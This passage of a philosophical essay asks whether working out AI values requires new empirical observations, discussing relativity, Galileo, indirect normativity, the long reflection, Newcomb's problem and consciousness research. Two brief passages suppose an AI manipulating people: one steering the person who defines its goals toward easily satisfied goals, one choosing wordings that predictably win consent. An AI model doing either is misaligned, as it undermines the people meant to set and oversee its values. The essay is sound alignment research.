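Simultaneity is a good test of this dispute. If someone had asked a physicist in 1850 to suppose every result that experiments with light would later produce, she might well have answered, as Lorentz did, that there is still a true state of rest and so a true simultaneity. If she had later seen the results and accepted Einstein's view, Chalmers would have to say that she had changed what she meant by "simultaneous" or had reasoned badly at one of the two times. Perhaps an ideal reasoner would have given Einstein's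 answer from the start. But the book of conditional answers would contain the answer she actually gave in 1850, and nothing would have prompted her to correct it.

### A billion cases

Suppose every conditional is knowable. Thirty independent yes-or-no findings can still come out in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. The ten-level version of HCH has about 1.1 billion days of thought, so spending one day on each case would use nearly all of them. Ten more findings would raise the number of cases to over a trillion. Someone who makes the thirty observations first has only one case to think about.

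But a group rarely needs a separate verdict for each case. The constant *n* has infinitely many possible values, and the derivation sorts them into three kinds of world. If only five of the thirty findings bear on a question, there are 32 cases to consider. If all thirty bear on it, but only the number of "yes" results matters, there are 31. Many moral questions can also be reduced to a few cases. Someone deciding whether to boil a lobster needs to know whether it feels pain, and can ignore most of what zoologists might discover about its nerves.

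Grouping the cases, though, requires knowing which differences matter, and one finding can change how much another matters. The relativity of simultaneity is a problem for presentism, but less of one if the collapse of quantum states is a real event that requires a special frame of reference. A philosopher who considered the two findings separately would miss this.

A group could also begin with the most likely cases. Suppose its members guess the result of each of the thirty experiments, and each guess has a 90 percent chance of being right. All thirty guesses will be right only about 4 percent of the time. But if the group prepares for every case in which five or fewer guesses are wrong, the actual case will be among them about 93 percent of the time. That requires working through 174,437 cases, which is less than 0.02 percent of the total.

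| Chance that each guess is right | Chance that at most five of thirty are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 93% |
| 70% | 8% |

So the method works well for people who know how much they know, but moderate overconfidence makes it fail badly. It is also least likely to cover the findings that did most to change philosophy. In 1850 almost every physicist would have been nearly certain that all observers agree about which distant events are simultaneous, so a group that ranked possible findings by likelihood would have put relativity near the bottom.

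### Cases that nobody can describe

The count assumes that somebody has written down the thirty questions. Nolan warns against imagining that a philosopher starts with "every coherent alternative crisply defined in front of her", since thinking of the alternatives is a large part of the work. Chalmers's basic truths are even harder to write down. His *Glossary (for Constructing the World)* defines the fundamental physical truths as those "in the language of a completed physics", so nobody can state them while physics is incomplete.

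The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that no definition of an ordinary word covers every possibility, because nobody can foresee them all. Chalmers can accept this, because people who hear an unforeseen case described can often judge without a definition whether the word applies, as they did with Smith and the Ford. But a closed group has to invent the descriptions that surprising observations often supply in ordinary life.

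Missing vocabulary is less of an obstacle than it seems, because one can describe an unknown thing by what it does. Chalmers's glossary gives the example of replacing talk of electric charge with talk of whatever property plays a certain role in physics. Someone in 1850 who knew nothing of genes could have written, "Suppose each parent passes on a random half of some hidden units." She could then have calculated that full siblings share half of them and first cousins an eighth, and perhaps arrived at Hamilton's rule. This hypothesis uses only the idea of inheritance by units, which requires no new concepts. It is much harder to believe that anyone in 1850 would have imagined two distant electrons sharing a single state.

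### Galileo's falling stones

Thought experiments might allow a closed group to learn about nature without observing it. A famous example comes from Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638). Followers of Aristotle believed that heavier bodies fall faster. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But together they weigh more than the heavy stone, so they should also fall faster. Galileo concluded that the Aristotelian view contradicts itself and that all bodies fall equally fast when there is no air resistance.

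The philosopher James Robert Brown argued in *The Laboratory of the Mind* (1991) that a few thought experiments, including Galileo's about falling bodies, give people new a priori knowledge of nature. Galileo used no new data, and his conclusion isn't a truth of logic, since bodies could have fallen differently. Brown proposed that the mind can sometimes grasp a law of nature directly, much as some philosophers think mathematicians grasp facts about numbers. He allowed that such insight can be mistaken.

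John Norton, the historian of relativity, has argued since the 1980s that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. They can only draw out what is already in their premises, and any premises about nature come from experience. In *small-e empiricism*, Norton (2026) bases this on the general principle that we can learn contingent truths, those about the world that could have been otherwise, only from experience. He thinks other methods have only confirmed what people had already established by experience.

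One can test the two views by looking for a hidden premise in Galileo's reasoning. He showed that if a slower body holds back a faster one, speed of fall can't depend on weight alone and increase with it. To conclude that all bodies fall alike, he also had to assume that nothing else about them affects their speed.

Electricity shows that this assumption could have been false. In a uniform electric field, an object's acceleration is proportional to its charge divided by its mass. If two objects have equal mass but one has twice the charge, they accelerate separately at 2 and 1 in some unit. Tied together, they have three units of charge and two of mass, and accelerate at 1.5. The slower object holds the faster one back without contradiction, even though the pair has more charge than either object alone. Gravity might have worked the same way, with a higher ratio of weight to mass for lead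 than for wood. Isaac Newton checked this by comparing pendulums with bobs of gold, lead, wood and other materials. In 2022 the physicists who ran the French satellite MICROSCOPE reported that titanium and platinum fall at the same rate to within a few parts in 10¹⁵.

Norton has the better case on this example. Brown could reply that Galileo saw, correctly, that material makes no difference, but the imagined scene would have looked the same to him if material did matter, so it is hard to see how he could have learned this by imagining it. The thought experiment still eliminated a theory that people had believed for centuries, and a group with no stones to drop could have done the same. The group could also have established that if nothing except weight can affect speed of fall, then all bodies fall equally fast, but somebody had to compare lead with wood to find out whether that condition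 is true.

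## Whether the philosophy behind AI values needs new observations

Anyone who builds a powerful AI system has to decide what it should aim for, and people disagree about which aims are good. Some researchers would postpone the disagreement by having the system act on whatever people would conclude if they thought about values long and carefully enough. This idea is attractive partly because people's present preferences are a doubtful guide. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, find it far from obvious that developers should align AI systems with human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. But if people do all this thinking without new observations, the system's aims could include a mistake that an experiment would have exposed.

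### What information the proposals allow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for the strategy of specifying a way to find the right values without specifying the values themselves. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) described a goal of this kind. To his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified one that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he did not think it was an adequate solution.

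The proposal starts from measurements of a person's brain, which determine a mathematical model of how she would respond to anything she might see. Next comes a thought experiment in which she has a computer of unlimited power and can think for as long as she likes. Whatever values she settles on become the AI system's values. Nobody has to run this process, because the AI system would reason about how it would probably turn out, much as a mathematician can prove that a huge number is even without working out all its digits. Christiano's short summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, explains the attraction. People facing a possible catastrophe can concentrate on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to someone "on a more relaxed schedule".

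The measurements of the person's brain capture her memories, and nothing from the outside world reaches her afterward. This is for safety, because she defines the AI system's goals, and if the system could send her information, it could steer her toward goals that are easy to satisfy. A comment on Christiano's summary argues that the process should therefore take no input at all. Another comment objects that nobody can make a self-contained map of the world or of human values, so the process has to include observation. Both worries are reasonable, but they conflict, because any channel that brings in observations could also be used to manipulate her.

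The unlimited computer makes up for some of the missing observations. Christiano suggests that the person could create colleagues for herself, perhaps by simulating worlds like the earth. She could also simulate a universe with Newton's absolute time and one in which simultaneity depends on motion, and see how experiments would turn out in each. But to learn which kind of universe she came from, she would need a record from her own, such as the position of the fringes in Fizeau's experiment. If she remembered enough such records, she could search for the laws that best explain them, and with unlimited computing power she might find laws no physicist had thought of.

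Simulation helps less with moral questions. One commenter doubted that any decent person would simulate the earth's history by brute force, because of the suffering it might contain. It would contain suffering only if the simulated people were conscious. The imaginary person couldn't find out whether they were by running the simulation, because they would say they were in pain either way.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano leaves all the hard work to simulated people. It recommends first making new observations in neuroscience to find out how humans make decisions, then improving that decision procedure by its own standards and giving an AI system the values that result.

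HCH, in which a person consults copies of himself, is as closed as Christiano's earlier proposal but lacks the unlimited computer. The philosopher William MacAskill's *long reflection* is much more open. In an interview, he imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years working out what is valuable, after humanity has made its own extinction very unlikely and before it settles other stars. He assumed they would have an "amazing empirical understanding of the world". In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he adds that societies should remain diverse and people should be fairly free to move between them. If many people leave one society for another, that is some evidence that the second is better.

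| Proposal | Knowledge at the start | What can arrive later |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect normativity (Christiano's version) | One person's memories | Results of unlimited computation |
| HCH | One person's memories and the question | Answers from copies of that person |
| Long reflection | Very advanced science | Results of different ways of living, and of people's choices among them |

Like Hugh in HCH, the imaginary person can recommend observations she can't make herself. She might tell the AI system to investigate whether fish feel pain before it builds any fish farms. Her instructions would also have to let later findings correct her.

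### Questions that stipulate their own facts

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that new observations are mostly unnecessary. The essay appeared in 2026 as a guest post for Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Bentham's Bulldog calls philosophy "mostly a priori" and infers that AI systems might make philosophical progress quickly, since they wouldn't have to wait for laboratory results. The essay gives about a 60 percent chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

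The essay's example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and a closed one. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both.

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever you choose. If you treat your choice as evidence about what the box contains, you expect 1,000,000*p* dollars from taking one box and 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*) from taking both, so taking one is better whenever *p* is above 0.5005. With *p* at 0.9, the expected amounts are $900,000 and $101,000. Others reply that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking both brings an extra $1,000 in either case.

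No experiment would settle this. If a thousand people played the game, those who took one box would leave much richer on average, but defenders of taking both boxes already expect that and say the predictor rewards irrationality. The problem stipulates every relevant fact, and the formula covers every value of *p*, so the only open question is what makes a choice rational.

An AI system could face something similar in practice, because anyone with a copy of its program could run it to predict what the system will do. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano is not convinced that people have to work out the right theory of such choices themselves, since they may be able to delegate that work to AI.

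Newcomb's problem is an unusually favorable example, though. Elsewhere in the essay, Bentham's Bulldog says that nobody can directly verify whether the A-theory or the B-theory of time is true. Even if so, experiments with light changed what an A-theorist can defend. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that people with enough competence in philosophy may be able to see that some moral theory is true, just as people with enough competence in biology can see that evolution is true. But biologists needed evidence as well as competence, and they had it in fossils, island species and the results of breeding.

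Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people know some things they cannot check, such as that stars continue to exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. AI systems could share the general ability to reason that gives people such knowledge. This argument resembles the by-product reply to Street and has the same weakness. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that reasoning might only make beliefs consistent, and leaves open whether a system that is superhuman at everything else would be superhuman at philosophy.

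### Proofs and the means of checking them

Recent mathematics is the best evidence of how far AI systems can get by reasoning alone. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of the company's internal models.

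In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. Only about a fifth were counterexamples, so the systems did more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

These results weaken one argument against closed deliberation, that reasoners who receive no new information won't think of anything surprising. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment from the mathematician Roman Sauer, whose favorite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found his trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as problems could be, and called the solutions "deeply creative". All the ingredients were already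 in the literature. An AI system with this ability and only the physics of 1700 could surely have found Ignatowsky's derivation.

It could not have found the value of his constant *n*, however, and, more importantly here, a philosophical argument is harder to check than a proof. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get those 372 results. The low success rate does little harm, because people can check a proof and discard it if it fails. For 42 percent of the problems, the results came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that verifies every step. The process also caught errors, which led OpenAI to withdraw three proofs and repair 14 others. If an AI system gave well-argued answers to 4,000 philosophical questions and 372 were correct, readers would have no comparable way to tell which ones.

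Even in mathematics, a small part of the checking is informal. The proof assistant Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but someone has to judge whether the formal statement matches the original problem. In ethics, nearly all the work is this kind of informal judgment. A program could verify that a conclusion about animals follows from five premises about suffering and rights, but someone would still have to judge whether the premises are true.

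Bentham's Bulldog describes the researcher Carl Shulman's plan for getting around this. Developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general principles. The developers would then compare the systems on questions whose answers they can check, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and trust the most successful one on questions whose answers they can't check.

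The plan uses observations to choose the reasoner rather than as premises in the philosophical argument. It is still empirical, because forecasts and scientific predictions can only be scored once the results are known. It also assumes that methods that work well in physics work well in ethics. Two systems might predict earthquakes and elections equally well but give different weight to the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and their scores would give no reason to prefer either. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reaching the right moral view may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

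In another plan from the same essay, philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning until the systems surpassed them, and those systems would then grade the next generation. The plan relies on good philosophy being easier to recognize than to produce. But experiments have shown that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas influences their judgments. If the philosophers who do the first grading have such faults without knowing it, they may pass them on to the AI systems, and every later generation could then approve of the same mistakes.

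### Whether an AI system can suffer

If AI systems can suffer, they may have moral claims, and good values would have to take those claims into account. Whether AI systems can suffer depends partly on what consciousness is, and experimenters can test rival theories of consciousness.

According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts information about it to many other brain areas. According to *integrated information theory*, consciousness depends on how strongly a physical system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Its supporters think areas toward the back of the cortex best meet this condition.

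In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of both theories in *Nature*, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of each theory helped design the test and agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and which results would count against it. The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

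Integrated information theory predicts that areas at the back of the brain will stay active and synchronized for as long as a person sees the picture. Workspace theory predicts a short burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it disappears, because the content of consciousness changes at both moments.

Each theory was partly right. Some areas at the back of the brain did stay active for as long as the picture lasted, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronization among them. The frontal areas carried information about what kind of thing people were seeing, but little about some other visible features, such as which way a face was turned. The predicted burst at the end was mostly missing.

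The experiment therefore challenged both theories without refuting either, since their supporters can revise the details and keep the central idea. But it illustrates a difficulty for closed deliberation. If a group had prepared one set of conclusions in case workspace theory is true and another in case integrated information theory is true, it would not have been ready for a result that went partly against both.

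The theories also have very different consequences for AI. Supporters of integrated information theory hold that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even if it perfectly simulated a human brain, because consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware. Workspace theory describes what a system does with information, so many philosophers think software could satisfy it. The experiment with pictures doesn't decide whether software could be conscious, because it studied which activity accompanies seeing something in human brains, which have both the physical structure and the way of processing information.

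Researchers can't simply repeat the experiment on a machine either. Studies of people rely on their reports of what they see, and we have good reason to trust those reports. An AI system that has learned from human writing will produce similar reports whether or not it is conscious. Researchers could look inside the system for something like a workspace. Finding one would be a real discovery about the system, but it would show that the system is conscious only if having a workspace is enough for consciousness.

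That premise may be impossible to test by experiment. If surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one by one with chips that did exactly the same job, she would say that she felt the same as before, because the chips would produce the same speech. She would behave the same way even if she gradually lost consciousness. Philosophers can argue about whether such a loss is possible, but they can't settle it by observing her behavior.

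The question also affects who should deliberate. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if only a conscious being can understand why pain is bad, people should build conscious AI systems to work on ethics. To do that, they would first need a way to tell which systems are conscious.

### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill thought that people learn what makes a life go well partly by trying different ways of living. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that as long as people are imperfect, "different experiments of living" are useful, as are different opinions. People can then compare the results, so they don't have to rely on custom.

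In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reads Mill's life as such an experiment. His father had raised him on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and only its quantity matters. In 1826, when he was twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the social reforms he was working for came about at once. He realized that he would not, and fell into a long depression. His education had been excellent by Bentham's standards, and Bentham's theory did not help him understand what had gone wrong. He began to recover when he read literature, including Wordsworth's poems, and came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others and that people need to cultivate their feelings.

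For Anderson, this means experience can count for or against a theory of the good. If people live by a theory and find their lives empty, and a rival theory explains why, they have a reason to prefer the rival. Mill's case is weak evidence by itself. Overwork or a difficult father could also explain his depression, and people often misjudge the causes of their own feelings. Evidence from many people living by different theories would be stronger, which is why Mill wanted people to live in varied ways.

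Mill's discovery depended on experience, even though all he did was ask himself a question. He could answer it because he had lived by Bentham's theory for years and could tell how little he now cared about its goal. As a boy, he might sincerely have answered yes.

Anderson later applied the same idea to whole societies, in a lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery. In her view, societies make moral progress by learning from such experiments. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, mention this as one rival to a more popular explanation, that large numbers of people reason their way to better beliefs. They ask what evidence there is for the popular explanation and conclude that nobody knows whether it is true.

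Rehren and Blunden's main example is a theory by Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, who think that people revise their moral beliefs when they notice that they are treating similar cases differently. Someone who learns that women do as well as men in demanding jobs may see that there is no reason to treat them differently. As evidence that this kind of reasoning changes minds, Kumar and Campbell cite experiments in which the order of trolley problems affected people's judgments. Rehren and Blunden object that these effects are small and have other explanations. In one experiment, the average judgment about turning a switch moved by half a point on a seven-point scale when people first read the dilemma about pushing a man. That is a much smaller change than going from accepting slavery to condemning it.

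Small changes could add up, but only if people reason about morality fairly often and the changes last. Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that have followed the same people over time to find out.

The historical evidence has gaps as well. Suppose more people learned the facts about a mistreated group during some period, and more people came to think the group deserved better. The people who learned the facts might not be the ones who changed their minds. The moral change might also have come first and made people curious about the facts, or growing prosperity might have caused both. Psychologists have also found that when contact between groups reduces prejudice, it does so mainly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy, with a smaller role for knowledge.

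Rehren and Blunden do not say that reasoning fails to produce moral progress, and they consider only reasoning by large numbers of people, which isn't quite what matters for closed deliberation. A few people could find the right answer by argument long before others accept it for different reasons. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned slavery outright in a sermon around the year 379, arguing that nobody can own a being made in God's image. Most governments took more than 1,400 years to agree with him. An AI system that acts on the conclusions of a few ideal reasoners could skip persuading everyone else.

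Still, new facts play a part in both explanations of moral progress. In Anderson's account, societies learn by trying things, and in Kumar and Campbell's, people start to reason toward better norms after they form more accurate beliefs about other groups. If either is right, a group that stopped learning about other people would lose one source of earlier improvements. It could still apply the facts it already had, as Gregory did in his sermon, but he was unusual.

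### Thinking without practical consequences

Some critics of the long reflection worry more about how people think when nothing practical depends on it than about missing facts. A tribe with badly mistaken beliefs about animals will go hungry, and a company that misunderstands its customers will lose money. Such failures give people information and a reason to use it. A society that had eliminated serious danger and put off expansion would lose much of this pressure. Ideas might then spread because people enjoy them or use them to show that they belong to the right group.

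If the society also stopped growing economically, people could get richer only at one another's expense, so they would have a strong motive to argue that they morally deserved a larger share. A ban on lying wouldn't prevent this, because people can mislead without saying anything false, for instance by repeating an analysis until it gives the result they want. Migration between societies would be an imperfect check, since a society might be pleasant to live in only because it extracts resources from its neighbors. MacAskill also wants to prevent any one culture from becoming powerful enough to dominate the rest, which might require limiting how many people a successful society could admit.

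An obvious reply is that practical success tests beliefs about the physical world, whereas the long reflection is about values. Critics can answer that engineering and commerce train people to follow an argument and admit mistakes, and that these habits carry over to ethics. This psychological claim is plausible, but they support it with examples rather than measurements.

One of these examples is Japan between the 1630s and the 1850s, when the government severely restricted foreign contact and, the critics say, the country made no great advance as a result. But Japanese mathematicians did well in this period. In 1683, Seki Takakazu described determinants, a basic tool of algebra, before any European had published on them. Mathematicians can catch one another's errors without foreign contact, so their success suggests that isolation does the most harm in subjects with no internal way to check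 answers, which seem to include ethics.

The argument also doesn't support using war and competition to test moral beliefs. War and competition favor beliefs that help people win, whether or not those beliefs are true. If a society conquers its neighbors because its members think outsiders don't matter, its success is no evidence that outsiders don't matter. Street finds the same gap between usefulness and truth in natural selection. The argument does give people who reflect on values a good reason to continue doing science and engineering and to go on living with the results of their decisions.

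### Extending human concepts to new cases

So far the discussion has assumed that the aim is to find correct answers. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, suggests in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) that some questions may have no correct answer independent of people. He describes a large part of philosophy as working out how to apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For instance, people are used to applying the concept of wrongness to how they treat other humans, and then have to decide whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments.

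AI systems will constantly have to extend concepts in this way, because they will meet situations that no human has faced. Carlsmith thinks how people would want them to do it may depend on accidents of human psychology. Teaching an AI system to do philosophy well would then be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to reason as humans would on reflection, and is more concerned about whether they will be disposed to do so.

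Carlsmith does not think that people must solve ethics before they build such systems. Many mistakes about concepts do little damage, and an AI system can often ask for guidance. Manipulation is his main example of a concept that people do need to clarify first. People disagree about whether it is manipulative to use emotional language to persuade a friend to see a doctor. An AI system that can predict exactly how someone will react to every possible sentence faces a much harder version of this question. It may not be able to ask for guidance neutrally, because it may know that one wording will get a yes and another a no.

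He notes that philosophers, especially in ethics, never get the kind of feedback that forecasters get when an event happens or doesn't. Observing that people have come to agree doesn't show that they agree on the right answer. The research he recommends includes collecting good examples of human philosophical reasoning and letting AI systems reflect on their own principles under safe conditions to see how they change.

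If Carlsmith is right that the desired philosophy depends on human psychology, developers would seem to need new observations of people, though he does not put it this way. What people would endorse on reflection would be a psychological fact that nobody knows yet. To study what they would endorse about manipulation, researchers could present people with cases in which an AI system persuades someone, and vary the order and wording. They could let participants hear objections from people who disagree, and ask them again after a month and after a year. It would be important to include people from many cultures. Rehren and Blunden found that such studies over time were missing.

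If the participants' judgments became more alike regardless of the order in which they first read the cases, an AI system would have something definite to learn. If the judgments depended permanently on which case people had read first, "what humans would conclude on reflection" would not pick out a single answer, and somebody would have to choose one. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay argues that philosophical traditions disagree so much that many of them must be wrong, so developers would have to impose one tradition on everybody or somehow reproduce them all.

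However many participants they have, such studies can use only cases that people understand, whereas Carlsmith worries most about cases too complicated to explain to anyone. Developers would have to extrapolate from the simple cases to the complicated ones, which again means extending a concept.

A closed process can supply some of these facts. In Christiano's 2012 proposal, the model of a person's brain is both the subject and the interpreter of the experiment, so reasoning about the process would reveal what that person would endorse, but much less about anyone else.

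Moral realists can say that ethical truths are a priori, so an ideal reasoner needs no survey to find them, but they have trouble explaining how anyone could check the answer. People who think that moral truth depends on human attitudes need many observations, but their answers can be checked. Bentham's Bulldog likewise argues that an AI system could find values more easily if they depend on what people would care about under certain conditions, because such facts are verifiable. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that nobody can verify which of the two views is correct.

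### How much each question depends on future findings

Questions about AI values differ in how much reasoners could accomplish today, with what people already know.

| Question | What reasoning could do now | What depends on future findings |
|---|---|---|
| How to choose when others can predict the choice | Compare the rival theories for every level of accuracy | How often AI systems face such predictors |
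| Whether a set of moral principles is consistent | Find contradictions and derive consequences | Very little |
| Which moral intuitions to trust | Decide which influences would be irrelevant | Which influences actually affect people's judgments |
| What counts as manipulation | Propose definitions and test them on imagined cases | What people would endorse on reflection, and what new forms of persuasion AI makes possible |
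| What makes a life go well | Criticize theories and suggest new ways to live | How people fare when they live in those ways |
| Whether an AI system can suffer | Work out what each theory of consciousness implies | Which theories survive, and what researchers find inside the system |

The questions are ranked roughly by how much they depend on observation, not by how difficult they are. Newcomb's problem has divided philosophers for more than fifty years, but new data would do almost nothing to help them resolve it. The question about suffering depends most on future findings, but even complete findings might not answer it, because people would still have to agree on whether the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness.

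Developers could reasonably treat the table's rows differently. An AI system could act on the closed group's conclusions about consistency without much risk that an experiment will overturn them. Its views on suffering and on what makes a life go well should stay open to revision, because relevant evidence is still coming in and some will come from ways of living that don't exist yet. The table should stay open to revision too, since a physicist in 1850 would probably have listed simultaneity among the questions no experiment could affect.
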